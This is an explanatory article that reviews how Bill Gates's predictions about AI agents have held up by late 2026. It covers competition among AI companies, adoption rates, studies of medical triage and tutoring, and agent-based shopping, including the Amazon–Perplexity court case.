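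Google and Microsoft both kept growing through two or three years of very popular chatbots, which can already draft a letter or answer a question. But these results are a year old, and personal agents reached the general public only in the autumn of 2026, so agents could still take customers from either company by 2028.

Gates also predicted that search advertising, social networking with advertising, shopping and productivity software would become one business. The products are converging. OpenAI offers search, documents and spreadsheets inside ChatGPT and began testing advertisements there in February 2026, while Meta, a social network company, now has Muse. But the companies' sources of revenue have hardly changed since 2023. Google still earns most of its revenue from advertising, and Microsoft's office division from subscriptions. If Gates meant that the same few companies would compete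 in all four markets, he was largely right, though Google and Microsoft were already in most of them when he wrote.

Gates's guess that no single company would dominate agents has held up so far. ChatGPT is well ahead in public use, with 44% of US adults using it in February, against 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot, 14% for Meta AI and 6% for Claude, according to Pew Research Center. But Anthropic, which makes Claude, took in more revenue than OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion to $6.7 billion, by Huxiu's figures. The lead in coding agents is also unsettled. Claude Code pulled far ahead in the spring, but in the four weeks to 10 August it grew by 5.2% while OpenAI's Codex grew by 20.8%. Olson worries that whoever controls the main assistants will have unprecedented power over the businesses that depend on them, and a handful of companies could have that power even if none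 of them dominates.

### How fast people are switching

In his August 2026 essay, Gates wrote that the personal computer took 20 years to significantly change how people work, Good Morning America reported. He expects AI to spread much faster because it runs on devices people already own and adapts to its users, whereas PC users had to buy a machine and learn to use it. He therefore thinks comparisons with past inventions lead people to underestimate AI. Serious Insights' *Bill Gates and AI Turbulence* objects that Gates treats several assumptions as settled, including rapid adoption through existing devices.

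The record on chatbots supports Gates. About 8% of US households had a computer in 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, and the share didn't reach half until 2000. Chatbots reached 49% of US adults a little over three years after ChatGPT appeared. The comparison is uneven because a chatbot is a free website and a computer cost thousands of dollars, but that difference is largely Gates's point. Use is also rising among people over 35 in nearly every country, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

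Using an agent requires more of people than using a chatbot, and phone owners won't necessarily give an agent access to their inbox. Pew found that among Americans who don't use chatbots, 60% cited lack of interest as a major reason, 54% cited concern about their personal information, and only 29% cited not knowing how to use them. Of these non-users, 4% thought it very or extremely likely that they would start within a year. An assistant that adapts to its user helps people who find computers difficult, but most non-users have other objections.

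OpenAI's agents have 35 million users, a number that would have to double about every five months to match ChatGPT's current 1.2 billion by the November 2028 deadline. Between July and September 2026, it doubled roughly every five and a half weeks. Growth can't continue at that rate for long, since agents would pass ChatGPT's whole user base by the following spring, but they would still be commonplace by the deadline even if growth slowed a great deal. The stronger reading of the prediction also requires those users to give up apps, and the 35 million includes anyone who gives an agent one job a week and does the rest in Excel.

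## Health care, education and shopping

Gates was most excited that agents would give everyone services that most people cannot afford, such as a tutor or a weekly therapist. In late 2026, people mostly turn to chatbots for these services, and trials show that chatbots can help. But many patients and students get much less from them than the technology could offer. In shopping, the shops are often the obstacle to using agents.

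### Health care

Gates expected agents to do basic triage, which means judging how urgently someone needs care, and to help health workers make decisions. He thought people in poor countries would benefit most, because many of them never see a doctor. He expected health agents to come later than other kinds, because mistakes can be fatal and people would first need to see evidence that the agents help.

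Many people already use chatbots for health information without that evidence. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' triage, cites a poll by the health research group KFF in which 32% of US adults had done so in the past year. Of those users, 41%, or about one in eight US adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) is the best study of whether this helps. Researchers at Oxford University gave 1,298 British adults one or two of ten medical scenarios. Each person had to imagine having the symptoms at home, name the conditions that might explain them, and choose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked. Given the scenarios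 directly, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%, no better than those who used their own sources.

People did not benefit from much of the models' knowledge because they left out symptoms and did not always pick the right suggestion from several. AAP's *Not a real doctor* gives the example of two men who asked about a brain bleed. The AI urged one to seek help immediately and told the other to rest in a quiet room.

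All three models date from spring 2024, and today's are much better at medicine. But the older models could already name the condition almost every time, so more medical knowledge would not fix the main problem. A newer model would have to be better at prompting patients for details they have left out.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for medical questions, in January 2026. Researchers soon tested it on written cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. According to *CARE-Bench*, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. These figures may not reflect ordinary use. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests accounts for some of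 the failures.

AI looks much stronger in tests against doctors. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has language models act as a panel of doctors who debate which question to ask or test to order next. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that it solved up to 85% of a set of cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The 21 doctors in the comparison solved about 20%, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that Microsoft had not let them consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues.

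In these simulated cases, the AI and the doctors requested findings from a written record. Someone had already examined the patient, noted what mattered and reached a diagnosis. Real patients forget things, describe symptoms badly and often have no condition that a doctor can name. A simulation also cannot show whether a better diagnosis would have made the patient healthier.

Evidence from real clinics is more modest. Korom and colleagues (2025), working with OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI that checked their decisions as they worked. This use of AI is close to what Gates had in mind for poor countries. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the AI, but the researchers did not find a clear difference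 in how many patients felt better afterwards. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a trial of a diagnostic chatbot with patients in an ordinary clinic, but a feasibility study mainly tests whether a clinic can use a tool safely.

Gates also expected agents to make therapy much cheaper and easier to get. In the best-known trial, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot they built at Dartmouth College. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among the depressed users and 31% among the anxious ones, considerably more than among people on the waiting list. However, a waiting list is a weak comparison because people who know they are getting help often report feeling better regardless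 of the treatment. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, so the results may not apply to people who confide in ChatGPT without such monitoring.

American states regulate AI in health care differently. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making treatment decisions, though therapists may use it for paperwork. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which the start-up Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for some long-term conditions. The pilot excludes controlled drugs, and a human has to write the first prescription. Neither state's rule prevents a chatbot from advising people on whether to see a doctor, which was the core of Gates's health prediction.

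### Education

Few families can pay for a private tutor, and Gates hoped agents would tutor every child who wanted it. If a child liked Minecraft, the agent would use the game to teach volume and area. His example of the best tutor available in 2023 was Khanmigo, a chatbot from the non-profit Khan Academy that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. He called text-based bots like it "just the first wave".

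Most students given Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, hardly used it in a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), who ran the trial and report it in *One Click Away*, believe it is the largest and longest of an AI tutor in public schools. They randomly chose the grades in which struggling students would practise on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away, during daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades continued their usual lessons, often using other maths software. Of the students with Khanmigo, 96% tried it at least once, but the median student sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days and messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

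The students with Khanmigo still learned slightly more, by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. A gain of 0.08 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Oreopoulos and Low point out that practice on Khan Academy without AI produces similar gains, so the AI may have added little or nothing. But the whole programme cost only about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

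Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, told Chalkbeat that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most students. His organisation has since redesigned its lessons to make Khanmigo part of the practice, and planned to bring the new version to all its partner districts in summer 2026. Making the tutor more visible will probably not be enough, since Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how much students used it when Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026.

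Gates's agent would offer help without being asked, and some evidence suggests that this works better. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot appeared unprompted, and some students had to master each exercise before moving on. Students who had both did somewhat better on a test a week later, but the gain was only marginally significant. Students may not use a tutor even when schools schedule time for it. LA School Report describes another programme in which schools expected students to use an AI tutor for an hour a week, but they averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

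The results are better when a teacher or researcher makes sure that students use the AI. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google and its partner Fab AI report a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the 48 classrooms built some of their maths lessons around Google's Gemini, with students working in pairs. After about two months, these students scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the other students, enough to move an average student to the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was also testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote the exams. Students who were already good at maths gained the most, although weaker students have more need of a tutor.

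Some trials have compared AI directly with human tutors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the maths platform Eedi tested an AI tutor on 165 students in five British schools, with a human tutor checking its messages before students saw them. Students with the AI tutor solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for students with human tutors alone. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equivalent gains from human tutoring and from an AI that planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. The margin for equivalence was generous, allowing learning gains to differ by up to a quarter of a standard deviation.

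In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) pooled 14 experiments and found an average learning gain of 0.19 standard deviations, compared with the 0.29 average they cite for structured human tutoring. Gates's hope is reasonable if AI tutors can deliver even half the benefit of human tutoring at a tiny fraction of the cost, but it also depends on students using them to learn.

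Many students use AI to avoid learning. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished 30% faster, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The students chose when to start, so something else in their lives might explain part of the fall. But the losses were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, as Contractor and Reyes note. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored the same, as one would expect if the harm came from skipping the work. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* warns that the effects of such unsupervised use could outweigh the gains from carefully run programmes.

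Randomised trials have found smaller losses, or none. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 75 of 153 students learning mathematical proof got early access to an AI helper. Their homework scores rose by 2.56 points, but they did no better than the other students on an exam without AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that Turkish high school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams without it. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers avoided the loss.

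Contractor and Reyes saw the same split in their own trial, in which 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students with access to ChatGPT scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, though the later gain could be due to chance. The gains lasted best among students who had asked for explanations, while the few who had ChatGPT write for them lost their advantage within the week.

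Gates now takes this risk seriously. He wrote in his August 2026 essay that AI would let people learn more than ever but "could also lead to many people learning less" (quoted in Education Week's *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education*, 2026).

### Shopping

In Gates's example, an agent reads all the reviews for someone who wants a camera, summarises them and recommends a model. It places the order once the person has decided. Gates predicted that agents would replace many shopping sites because they would find the best price and would not be "restricted to just a few vendors".

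Chatbots can already read reviews and recommend a camera, but companies have found it harder to let them take the order. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from some sellers without leaving ChatGPT, and Etsy, Walmart and Shopify signed up. By March 2026, OpenAI was moving to apps that retailers run inside ChatGPT (Mishra, 2026, *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps*). In a blog post quoted by MediaPost, OpenAI said the first version was not flexible enough. OpenAI said it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. Shoppers can now choose a product in ChatGPT and pay in Walmart's app without switching programs, but Walmart still makes the sale and keeps its relationship with the customer.

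OpenAI's dots go further because they can pay on other companies' websites in the United States, but buying through agents is still uncommon. In EY's 2026 survey, 10% of adults had bought something through an agent. EY defines agents broadly, so even that figure may overstate how many people had done the kind of shopping Gates described.

Salesforce credited AI and agents with influencing a fifth of worldwide online sales in the 2025 holiday season, the latest with complete figures. But Salesforce sells AI agents to retailers. Its figure includes product recommendations and customer service on shops' own sites, so it does not measure how often an agent placed an order.

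Amazon, the largest online shop in the United States, has tried to keep other companies' agents out. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Amazon told the AI company Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity still released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that signed in to customers' Amazon accounts, with their permission, and shopped for them. Perplexity declined to label the agent's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them.

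Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

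The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August 2026, becoming the first federal appeals court to rule on agents under the anti-hacking law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges reasoned that the customer was the one using Amazon's computers, with the agent's help, so Perplexity was probably not breaking in. The decision favors agents, but the judges limited it to the facts before them and left open whether agents' makers could be liable under other laws, as Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports. The case went back to the lower court, and shops can still try to block agents by technical means.

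Amazon argued that Comet broke its terms of service, made shopping worse and put customers' privacy at risk, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Amazon also complained that it had to filter out agents' visits before charging advertisers. That complaint suggests a strong commercial motive, because Amazon earns tens of billions of dollars a year from brands that pay for a prominent place in its search results, and visits by agents put that income at risk. An agent looking for the best-value camera also won't add a memory card and a bag on impulse. A shop that lets agents in may become just one entry in a price comparison, while the agent's maker gets to know the customer.

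Amazon is keener on its own agents. It has been testing a feature called Buy for Me, which buys products from other brands' websites while the customer stays in Amazon's app.

Shops that sell mainly on price have less to lose from outside agents, and a small shop may welcome customers who would not otherwise have found it. But Gates's claim that agents would not be tied to a few vendors also depends on the big sellers. Agents that rely on partnerships can buy only from partners, and agents that use websites as a person would can buy only from shops that don't or can't block them. Someone who asks an agent for the cheapest camera may therefore get the cheapest one from the shops the agent can use, and may not know which shops it missed.
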